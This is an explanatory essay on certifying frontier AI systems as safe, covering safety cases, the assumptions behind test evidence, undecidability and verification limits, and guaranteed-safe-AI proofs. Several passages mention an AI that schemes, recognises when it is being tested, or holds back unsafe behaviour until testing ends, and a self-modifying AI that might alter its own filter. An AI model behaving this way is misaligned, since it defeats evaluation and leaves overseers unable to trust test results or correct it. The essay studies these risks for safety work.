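# Safety cases and case-specific assumptions in certifying frontier AI systems

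## What it means to certify an AI system as safe

Certifying a frontier AI system as safe means formally stating, after an assessment, that it meets specified safety requirements. A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools, safeguards and software around it. Engineers and regulators have long made such statements about power stations and oil platforms. Making them about AI gives practical importance to an old question about evidence, which is whether the same formal test could settle the safety of every system or whether each verdict needs further information about the particular system, its tests and its use.

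*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) describes a case in which a company has built a capable, largely autonomous coding assistant. The company hopes to offer it to the public, use it in confidential government work and let it help train later AI systems. But the assistant might write insecure code because it lacks skill or contains a bug, because training gave it unintended goals, or because an outsider tampered with its training data. The company therefore runs a large battery of tests and will release the assistant only if they reveal no vulnerabilities. If they reveal none, someone must still certify the assistant as safe, and what that person can justifiably claim depends on more than the test results.

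### What the signer asserts

The terminology of certification comes from two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an attestation as the issue of a statement that an object demonstrably fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated. The signer therefore vouches that a particular object, within a particular scope, meets a particular list of requirements, not that it is safe in general.

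The standard reserves "certification" for attestation by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. It calls a company's attestation to its own product a "declaration", though everyday speech uses "certify" for both. The people who rely on the statement (a board deciding on release, a ministry buying the assistant, the customers of a bank whose software the assistant wrote) usually cannot repeat the tests, and the statement alone gives them no legal guarantee. The issuer can suspend or withdraw it if the product stops meeting the requirements.

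The same standard distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Checking that the coding assistant wrote no insecure code in its tests is verification. The claim everybody wants, that it will not write insecure code for customers, requires validation.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, given their society's current values. Electropedia's entry *safety* (2023), which the IEC wrote for electrical energy storage, adds that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". The ISO/IEC guide also advises against using "safe" or "safety" as an adjective.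 It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because readers take the latter as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

Under this definition, the same assistant, with the same rate of mistakes, could be safe for hobbyists' websites and unsafe for a hospital's drug-dispensing software. A regulator could set one tolerable level of risk for all systems, but whether an assistant met it would still depend on how it was used, because the probability of harm also depends on who is exposed and whether anyone can catch a mistake in time.

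### The model and the system around it

The company trained a model, a network whose numerical settings turn an input into an output. Its customers will use a larger system that contains the model. Under a recital of the European Union's AI Act, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission's help desk for the Act applies this distinction to AI agents, a loose term for AI software that carries out tasks with some independence. According to the help desk, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system because it has an interface. The coding assistant fits that description.

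The same model could be used in a chat window, where a programmer reads each suggestion, or in a pipeline that merges code overnight with nobody watching. These are different operational contexts, meaning that they differ in who uses the system, for what purpose, with what access and under what oversight. Evidence about the model supports certifying either system only when combined with a further assumption about the rest of that system.

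People also dispute where an AI system's boundary lies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of Clearview AI, a US firm that built a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. Regulators said the system violated privacy rights. Clearview replied that the recognition algorithm and the database were separate components, and that the algorithm was neutral. It continued to operate in most of the United States, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The paper grants that differences in privacy law mostly explain this, so the case is weak evidence that definitions decide outcomes. Clearview's reply is still decent evidence that a company under scrutiny may pick the boundary that suits it.

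### Criteria and assumptions

A *universal criterion* is a test of safety meant to apply unchanged to every system. One example, though a bad criterion, would be "Release any system that gives no dangerous answer to this fixed list of ten thousand prompts." The ISO/IEC definition of safety is worded broadly enough to cover both ladders and language models, but it is not a universal criterion because nobody can use it as a test before deciding which risks are tolerable in the case at hand.

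A *formal criterion* is a test of safety that people can apply by rule or calculation, without judgement about the particular case. NHTSA, the US government's road safety agency, uses one to award crash-test stars. It runs a car into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour with two belted dummies in the front seats, one the size of an average man and the other the size of a small woman. Instruments measure the forces on each dummy, and the agency converts these into a chance of serious injury. A seat earns five stars if that chance is below 10 per cent and one star if it is above 40 per cent.

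British safety law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". Barrell (1992), who then headed the offshore division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the duty-holder has to weigh the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it. Applying this standard takes judgement about the particular installation rather than a fixed threshold, and the burden of proof stays with the duty-holder.

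The stars are formal, but their authority rests on facts about roads and cars, which change. NHTSA treats its barrier test as equivalent to a head-on collision between two similar vehicles, each at 35 miles per hour, so it tells buyers to compare frontal ratings only between cars within 250 pounds of each other. The agency introduced tougher tests with the 2011 models, and its *2011-Newer Vehicles* warns against comparing the new stars with the old. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *About our tests*, most vehicles did badly when US insurers began their front-crash test, and today all of them earn good ratings in its original version, while protection in the back seat has lagged behind. A test that every car passes no longer separates one car from another, so somebody has to decide what to measure next. Before NHTSA updates its programme, it asks the formal question of whether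 an objective test procedure exists, but it also asks whether the change meets a significant safety need, whether suitable vehicle designs exist, and whether the change could improve safety.

A *background assumption* is a premise, other than the claim under test, that someone needs in order to draw a conclusion from a test or proof. Kovařík and colleagues write that all evaluations of AI share the background assumption that behaviour during testing is informative about what the system will do once people use it. Their standard example of its failure is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected the test and switched to a low-emission mode. The readings could be accurate and the conclusion about emissions on the road still false. They also cite HP printers that accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but started to reject them after a firmware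 update with a built-in delay of several months. The record of a test is evidence rather than a background assumption. The signer has a record that the coding assistant's output passed every check, but assumes that the checking software can recognise a vulnerability.

Philosophers have a general thesis here, the *holism of testing*: a test checks a hypothesis only jointly with background assumptions.

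A *case-specific assumption* is a background assumption about a particular system, its tests or its operational context. An example is "This assistant cannot tell our test projects from a customer's real ones," which assumes that the assistant lacks *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell that it is being tested. This assumption matters most if the assistant might be *scheming*, that is, covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The rules of probability used to estimate a failure rate from a run of passes are also background assumptions, but they are not case-specific because they are the same for coding assistants, printers and dice.

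### The four components of a safety case

A certificate has room for only a sentence or two, so the reasoning behind it needs a longer document. For frontier AI, the leading proposal for this document is the *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated operational context. The paper draws four components from this definition: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

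The objective of a safety case defines "safe enough". In one illustrative sketch, a system poses unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million per year or higher. An objective has to concern outcomes, so statements about the process ("we tested with the best available techniques") or the product ("the design follows the standard") don't qualify.

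The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that, if true, together imply it. Buhl and colleagues use four strategies from earlier work by Clymer and colleagues. An *inability argument* holds that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. The others hold that control measures would stop the system, that it reliably behaves well although it could do harm, or that other AI systems have assessed it as safe. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rest on inability until capabilities grew too strong for that argument to work. It hardly works for the coding assistant even at the start, since anything skilled enough to write secure code can presumably write insecure code as well. The company will have to argue from control or trustworthiness, for which the methods were much less mature.

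Evidence can include test results, reports from outside experts who tried to break the system, expert judgement, mathematical proofs and records of company procedure. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model through the developer's servers, and an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. Once the system exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

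Many case-specific assumptions appear explicitly in the scope of the safety case. Others are less visible within the argument, such as the assumption that users cannot make the system misbehave if testers could not.

The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator acts on it. All of them presume the system is unsafe until someone convincingly argues otherwise. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Developers often draw the argument as a diagram to make defeaters easier to find.

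None of this guarantees a good argument. Critics of safety cases in older industries say they give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, that nobody yet knows how to argue robustly that a frontier system is safe, so nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for one.

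### From reactors and oil platforms to AI

Safety cases developed in British regulation, mostly after accidents. The nuclear industry came first. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required every nuclear plant to obtain a licence, and a standard licence condition calls for an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). In 1972 an inquiry under Lord Robens set out the principle that, in workplaces generally, those who create a risk must control it, and regulations should set goals instead of prescribing solutions. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people on the site after a badly executed change to the process. Regulations in 1984 then required manufacturers with major hazards to write a safety report about their own sites.

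UK offshore oil operators were not required to submit safety cases when fires and explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators delivered 214 of the 215 cases on time, and Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* records that the other came from Norway a day late.

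In Barrell's account, onshore reports only had to give certain information. An offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate for the installation as a whole, not just item by item, and the regulator had to accept it. Wilkinson adds that once the case was accepted, running the platform in any way other than the case described became an offence. The operator's assumptions about its own platform therefore became conditions it had to meet.

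Safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024, through papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, and a research programme at the AI Security Institute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from the older safety-engineering tradition, think much was lost in the move to AI (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it passed a test. The AI literature mostly argues from tests run shortly before release. This criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe the safety case as a living document from design onwards, but the difference is real. The less a developer can explain why a system behaves well, the more the case depends on the assumption that it will behave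 in deployment as it did in tests.

### Three claims that sound alike

Disputes about certifying AI often run together three claims:

- No general procedure can decide safety for every system.
- Nobody can show any specific system to be safe.
- People can show a specific system to be safe, but only under stated assumptions.

Whether a general procedure can certify AI systems as safe is a mathematical question. A procedure is *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe system, and *complete* if it never rejects a safe one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a procedure that rejects everything is sound. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues from a classic theorem about computer programs that no sound and complete procedure can guarantee an answer for every possible AI model.

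Melo and colleagues also stress the word "arbitrary", because some specific systems can be proved to follow a rule even if many cannot. They describe one way to build such a system. Take a model that is certain to finish its computation, and add a filter that checks each output against a fixed rule. If an output breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with a harmless reply that the rule allows. The whole system then satisfies the rule on every input, which refutes the idea that nobody can prove anything about any specific system. The proof shows that the system is safe only on the assumption that the rule captures what people mean by safe, and Melo and colleagues call defining that rule the main practical difficulty.

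*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from the same theorem that no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour "over the full input domain". The theorem concerns procedures that must work for all programs, so it does not show that any particular system is impossible to certify. The paper also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but this shows at most that, for any given formal framework, some true statements about safety cannot be proved within it.

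The claim about stated assumptions does not depend on the mathematics. Even if a machine could predict every output of every program, someone would still have to establish which outputs a hospital can tolerate and whether anyone checks them before they reach a patient. A safety argument for a deployed system that used no premise about that system, its tests or its use would refute the claim. Finding such premises throughout existing safety cases would not prove it, because the people who wrote those cases may have lacked a better method.

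The three claims have different consequences for a company deciding whether to certify an AI system as safe. If no general procedure for checking safety exists, the company should stop waiting for one, but it may still certify a specific system. If nobody could show any specific system to be safe, the company should not certify one at all. If a system is safe only under certain assumptions, the certification is only as reliable as the list of assumptions it rests on, and somebody has to keep checking that list after release.

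## Why no general procedure can decide safety for every system

Researchers have given three main arguments that no general procedure can decide safety for every system. The first is based on the context in which people use a model, the second on what a program can determine about other programs, and the third on how long doing so takes. Each argument rules out something slightly different, and how much it rules out depends on what information the procedure has.

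### The argument from context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that people have to specify a context before they can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe. Applied to certification, the argument goes like this:

1. A criterion that examines only the model gives the same verdict every time it examines the same model.
2. Some models are safe in one deployment and unsafe in another.
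3. For any such model, the criterion gives the wrong verdict about at least one of the two deployments.

The first premise is true by definition, so the argument depends on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many honest office emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would therefore have to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology, where most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general.

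Physical machines make it easier to see that a system's safety depends on where it is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it has to limit its force. In the factory it mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to disable its autonomy before they start work. A robot that had this protection but no force limit could be safe in the factory and unsafe in the care home.

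Context can change what a model does as well as how much harm follows. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that prompts, retrieved documents, tools and users' working habits shape a model's behaviour. Someone who examines the model on its own may never see the behaviour that customers get.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mostly to deliberate or careless misuse, and think it holds less strongly for accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. The phishing example fits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent instructed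 to write the email, build the fake login page and send both would have most of the evidence of phishing, unless the attacker split the job into innocent-looking pieces.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that intervening at the level of the model sometimes makes sense. That seems right, but it does not refute the argument, because training can make a model safer in most deployments without making one safety verdict correct for all of them.

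*Position* (2026) suggests a better reply by recommending hard limits on what a model can do. Developers would impose these limits through the training data, the model's internal settings and the software around it, and the limits should hold even when somebody tries hard to get past them. If a model could not help with a certain harm, it would be safe with respect to that harm in every deployment, and one verdict would be enough. A criterion that passed only such models would be sound but incomplete, since it would reject every model that is safe only because a pharmacist or a programmer checks its work. *Position* itself lists the dual-use nature of knowledge as an unsolved problem, and this is the same difficulty that arises with synthetic biology.

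The other response to the argument from context is to have the procedure examine the whole system, its users, their access and the oversight. The argument doesn't apply to a procedure that takes all of this as input, but then somebody has to supply the description for each case. Covering every possible context in advance is hard even for simple parts. A car-safety standard lets engineers analyse a component separately from its use. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor analysed this way, for which the engineers had to consider one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle with one for each front wheel, and several arrangements that drove only the rear wheels. This was more complex than analysing one actual car.

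### Rice's theorem

No program can decide, for every system, whether it will ever produce an unacceptable output, even given a full description of the system and exact agreement on which outputs are acceptable. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953.

A property of a computer program is *semantic* if it depends only on what the program does and not on how its code is written. "Never prints a customer's password" is semantic, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. According to Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is *undecidable*, which means that no program can take the code of an arbitrary program and always answer correctly, in a finite time, whether that program has the property.

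The proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program eventually finishes or runs forever. If someone had a halting checker that was always right, they could write a program that ran the checker on its own code, looped forever if the answer was "finishes", and stopped if the answer was "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

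Rice's theorem follows because a perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a short version of the argument in a preprint about gatekeepers for code that AI assistants write. The forbidden action in the example is opening a safe. Take any program M, and write a new program R with two instructions:

1. Run M without showing any output.
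2. If M finishes, open the safe.

If M runs forever, R never does anything visible and is safe. If M finishes, R opens the safe and is unsafe. Anyone who could always tell whether R was safe could therefore always tell whether M finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property. The programmer checks whether a program that does nothing visible has the property, picks a program for which the answer is different, and has R behave like that program once M finishes. Pérez-Acle takes the safe-opening version from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which applies it to the question of whether an AI would harm people.

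In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the journal version of their 2024 preprint, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI. They assume that people have already written their values into a "judge function", a program that takes an input and an output, and in some versions the context, and returns true if the output is acceptable. An AI model is a program, and whether the judge function approves all its outputs depends only on what the model does, so this property is semantic. It is also non-trivial, because a programmer can write one program that always gives an approved reply and another that gives a forbidden one. Rice's theorem therefore applies, and they conclude that no verifier works for every AI model. They assume a perfect definition of acceptable behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on human values being vague.

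Programs less artificial than R also cause trouble. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture there is no such number, but nobody has proved this, and computers have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The program is a few lines long and anyone can read it, yet certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran it for a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and it never opened the safe. In the same test, a program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million opened the safe at step 1,001.

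Anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe, but watching a safe program never rules out that it will open the safe at the next step. Duties are even harder to check than prohibitions. Pérez-Acle proves that when a program must eventually answer every customer, no method can confirm all the programs that comply, and none can confirm all the programs that don't.

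### What undecidability leaves open

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys impossibility theorems, including Rice's theorem, and concludes that limits on deduction rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. It also warns that some of the theorems contain implicit assumptions that limit their application. Rice's theorem concerns an unlimited class of programs that can use unlimited time and memory, and both conditions matter when applying it.

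The safety of any single program is decidable. One procedure can answer "safe" for every program and another can answer "unsafe", and one of the two will be right about any given program. This is true even of the Goldbach program, although we don't know which procedure is right about it. In such a case the certifier lacks a proof, and the theorem does not settle whether one exists for a particular system such as the coding assistant. Brcic and Yampolskiy's conclusion would be too strong if read as a statement about every particular system.

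Most programs do not behave like the ones in the proof. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Among those whose status a sound method could settle, only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. This is only weak reassurance about frontier AI systems, which are neither tiny nor random. If such a system were scheming, it might wait until the test ended before behaving unsafely, which would make it more like a program written to defeat the checker.

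Real computers also have finite memory. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have finite numerical precision and a fixed context window (a limit on how much text they can process at once). Melo and colleagues note that a network with a fixed input length of *L* bits has 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs, so a computer could in principle try every one.

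In practice it could not. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and we consider only prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts is

100,000<sup>1,000</sup> = (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>1,000</sup> = 10<sup>5,000</sup>.

The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

There is often a faster method than trying everything, but not for every program. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs with *m* bits of memory, any checker that is always right needs on the order of 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps. With a time limit of a million steps, a checker can find out whether a program opens the safe by running it for a million steps. But no checker can be much faster than that on all programs and always right, because a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then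 does the opposite of what the checker predicted. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of eight checkers, including one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that flipped a coin. Only the checker that ran the program for the whole time limit got the answers right.

AI agents are also hard to classify as finite or unlimited systems. A single call to a language model always ends, because developers cap the number of tokens it can produce. But as Melo and colleagues noted in their preprint, developers can put the model inside a loop that calls it repeatedly, and the cap on each call doesn't guarantee that the agent stops.

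### How long it takes to check a network

For a finite system, the obstacle is time. Many neural networks consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units), each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A typical safety rule for a small network might require the output to stay above 0.5 for every input in a certain range. As Agarwal reports, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking rules of this kind is *NP-complete*. Running the network quickly confirms whether a proposed input breaks the rule. But no known method always finds such an input, or rules one out, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Such a method would also solve many other problems in scheduling, routing and circuit design, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

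The difficulty comes from the number of ways the ReLUs can be on or off. If we fix which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and checking the rule is easy. But a network with 300 units can have up to 2<sup>300</sup> (about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>) such patterns. Good solvers skip most of them and can handle moderately sized networks. NP-completeness, like Rice's theorem, only concerns the worst cases in a class.

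Building on this, Agarwal argues more broadly in an unreviewed preprint that no procedure for certifying alignment over all inputs can be sound, complete and *tractable* at once. A procedure is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Any two of the three properties are possible together. Exact solvers are sound and complete for simple rules on bounded networks, but can take exponentially long. Bound propagation, which pushes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer to calculate guaranteed limits on the output, is sound and fast but often fails to reach a verdict. A procedure that certifies every system is complete and fast but useless, because it also certifies misaligned systems.

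Agarwal derives this trilemma from two theorems. One combines NP-completeness with Rice's theorem, and the other is supposed to hold even with unlimited computing power. A tractable procedure can query a system on only a limited number of inputs, and for any such set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give identical outputs. A sound procedure then has to reject both, so it is incomplete.

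### One query is sometimes enough

Agarwal uses a system small enough to check by hand to illustrate the theorem about queries. The system takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than a fixed parameter θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of the interval, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. An evaluator who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets 1 every time from both systems and cannot tell them apart.

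But an evaluator who knew how the system works, and knew that the boundary was 0.05, would not choose those nine inputs. One query at *x* = 0.05 does far better:

| Parameter θ | Status | Output at *x* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | aligned | 1 |
| exactly 0.05 | aligned | 0 |
| 0.06 | misaligned | 0 |

The evaluator certifies the system if the output is 1 and rejects it if the output is 0. This rule never certifies a misaligned system, and it rejects an aligned one only when θ is exactly 0.05. An evaluator who can read θ doesn't need any queries, because comparing θ with 0.05 decides every case correctly, including θ = 0.05.

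Agarwal also proves that, with *n* queries, a sound verifier will wrongly reject all the aligned systems in an interval of width at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)), which is 0.05 for nine queries. However, the proof sets the boundary after the evaluator has chosen the queries, in the middle of the widest gap they leave. In effect, the evaluator learns the safety requirement only after testing. The theorem has a similar mismatch, because Agarwal defines a verifier as receiving the system, but in the proof it sees only the system's answers. The impossibility therefore holds only when the form of the system, the boundary or the parameter is withheld from the verifier.

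People do withhold such things, and an outside evaluator may be able to access a model only by sending it prompts. The evaluator then faces the ordinary statistical limits of testing. The trilemma also still holds, because it does not depend on the theorem about queries. "No sound and complete procedure is tractable" and "no sound and tractable procedure is complete" both mean that no procedure has all three properties. For ReLU networks, this follows from NP-completeness, given the standard belief that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also derives the trilemma without relying on sampling.

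Agarwal's claim that there are two independent barriers, each of which would remain if the other were removed, is wrong. Someone with a real network's parameters has all the information about how it will respond to each input. The remaining task, working out what the parameters imply, is the computational problem that Katz and colleagues studied.

Agarwal's experiment doesn't support the claim. It applied bound propagation to larger and larger parts of a square, using a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The method certified areas up to 49 per cent of the square and reached no verdict at 64 per cent or above. Agarwal reads this as confirmation of the trilemma. But each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is a linear formula on each piece, so an exact solver could settle the whole square almost at once.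 The failure to reach a verdict is therefore a limitation of bound propagation. Withholding certification may even have been correct, since the network had reached only 95 per cent accuracy in training and might have broken the rule somewhere in the square.

### Building systems that are easy to check

Knowing a system's structure can make an otherwise hopeless question easy, so Melo and colleagues propose that developers choose structures with that in mind. Their approach starts with a finite set of components that have been proved to obey the rule, and ways of combining them that preserve this property. Any system built this way obeys the rule, so nobody has to check it afterwards. Their filter, which replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one, is a simple case. In their even simpler worked example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a final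 step forces the estimate to lie between 0 and 1.

Melo and colleagues also require agents to always stop. A counter could force an agent into a final state after a set number of steps, and there should be few enough final states, around 32, for specialists to examine each one. They suggest a limit on the order of 2<sup>80</sup> steps as tractable, which is generous, since a computer making a billion steps per second would take about 38 million years to reach it. Guaranteed stopping makes it possible to decide whether an agent is aligned, but they stress that it does not make the agent aligned, and it rules out agents that keep working indefinitely.

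Software engineers already rely on restrictions like these. As Pérez-Acle describes, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. With *proof-carrying code*, the supplier of a program must also supply a proof of its safety, which the recipient only has to check. Both methods are sound but incomplete. Pérez-Acle shows that this can be good enough, because a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program if it has a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. No one has yet produced such a list for frontier AI systems.

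*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* objects that Melo and colleagues have moved the problem without solving it. It accepts that exhaustive search can settle the safety of one fixed, finite system, but argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems, and that an AI that rewrites itself could turn into one nobody has checked. This is a good objection to certifying such an AI once and for all, but a weaker one to the filter, which works with any model that is certain to stop. If the AI cannot alter the filter and every new version still stops, the guarantee holds for each new version. Whether the AI can alter the filter depends on how its developers have built and secured that particular system.

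A more serious limitation is that the filter checks outputs one at a time. Melo and colleagues concede that an agent running in a loop may not satisfy a judge they defined for a single output. An agent could do harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable, and a phishing email would pass any filter that checks only the email. To catch it, the judge would need information about the attachment, the recipient and what the agent did next. Proving anything about those requires a mathematical model of the world outside the computer.

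## What a mathematical proof of safety still assumes

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building such a model and using it to prove things about one AI system at a time. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because a verifier that finds no proof can withhold its approval. They call the approach *guaranteed safe AI*, and it has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
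- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

With a world model, a verifier can check rules about outcomes, such as "never give advice that injures the person who follows it", as well as rules about outputs. But the result then shows only that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. To conclude that the system is safe, one must also assume that the model is accurate enough and, as with Melo and colleagues' filter, that the specification captures what people mean by safe.

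Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. The lowest level for world models has no model, and the assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data. At a higher level, human experts audit the whole model, and at a still higher one, somebody has proved that it agrees with the basic laws of physics. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Ordinary testing and most automated attempts to break the system rank below those three. A guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of failure, so it need not show that failure is impossible.

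### A DNA synthesiser that refuses listed sequences

One of the easier applications that Dalrymple and colleagues mention is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser builds DNA molecules that customers specify as strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Suppose the machine's control program compares every order with a list of forbidden sequences and refuses any order that contains one.

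A forbidden sequence of *k* letters could start at *m* − *k* + 1 places in an order of *m* letters. The program checks all of these places for every sequence on the list and sets a marker if it finds a match. No later instruction clears the marker, and the program starts synthesis only if the marker is not set, so it refuses every order that contains a listed sequence. This argument covers all 4<sup>1,000</sup> (about 10<sup>602</sup>) possible orders of 1,000 letters, which are too many to test.

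So far this is a proof about a program. People want to know that no dangerous DNA will leave the machine, and that conclusion needs further premises:

| Premise outside the proof | How it could fail | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains every sequence the machine must refuse | Nobody has yet listed a newly discovered pathogen | Biologists can find gaps, but cannot show that none remain |
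| The sensors report truly | A sensor reports the right chemical when a technician has loaded the wrong one | Engineers can calibrate the sensors and analyse samples of the finished DNA |
| The hardware matches its model | A faulty memory chip alters an order after the program has checked it | Inspectors can examine the machine, but only as it is on that day |

The list is part of the specification, and a better understanding of physics would not complete it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. They also warn that a simple stand-in for harm can work well in normal situations and fail once a capable system optimises against it. A list that catches careless customers might not stop an AI system searching for an unlisted sequence with the same effect.

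The hardware premise has already failed elsewhere, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to build machines from simple parts, such as sensors and memory devices, each with its own proof and a way to reveal tampering. This replaces an assumption about a complicated machine with assumptions about simpler components, including that the factory made them as designed.

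Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how doubts about the model weaken the guarantee. Suppose that the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and that the proof covers *n* steps. The system then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each order counts as a step and ε is one in a million, this is 99.9 per cent over 1,000 orders, 90.5 per cent over 100,000 and 36.8 per cent over a million. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the machine and its surroundings, not from the proof. Estimating ε from ordinary orders is also risky, because a malicious customer who knows of a gap in the list will order the missing sequence.

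Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring a system to pass verification again after a limited time, which keeps *n* small. They also suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong and having a backup system ready to take over. A self-driving car, for example, needs a backup because it cannot simply switch off its controller in traffic.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that, in the near term, proofs will not give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, calls this one of the two most substantive critiques.

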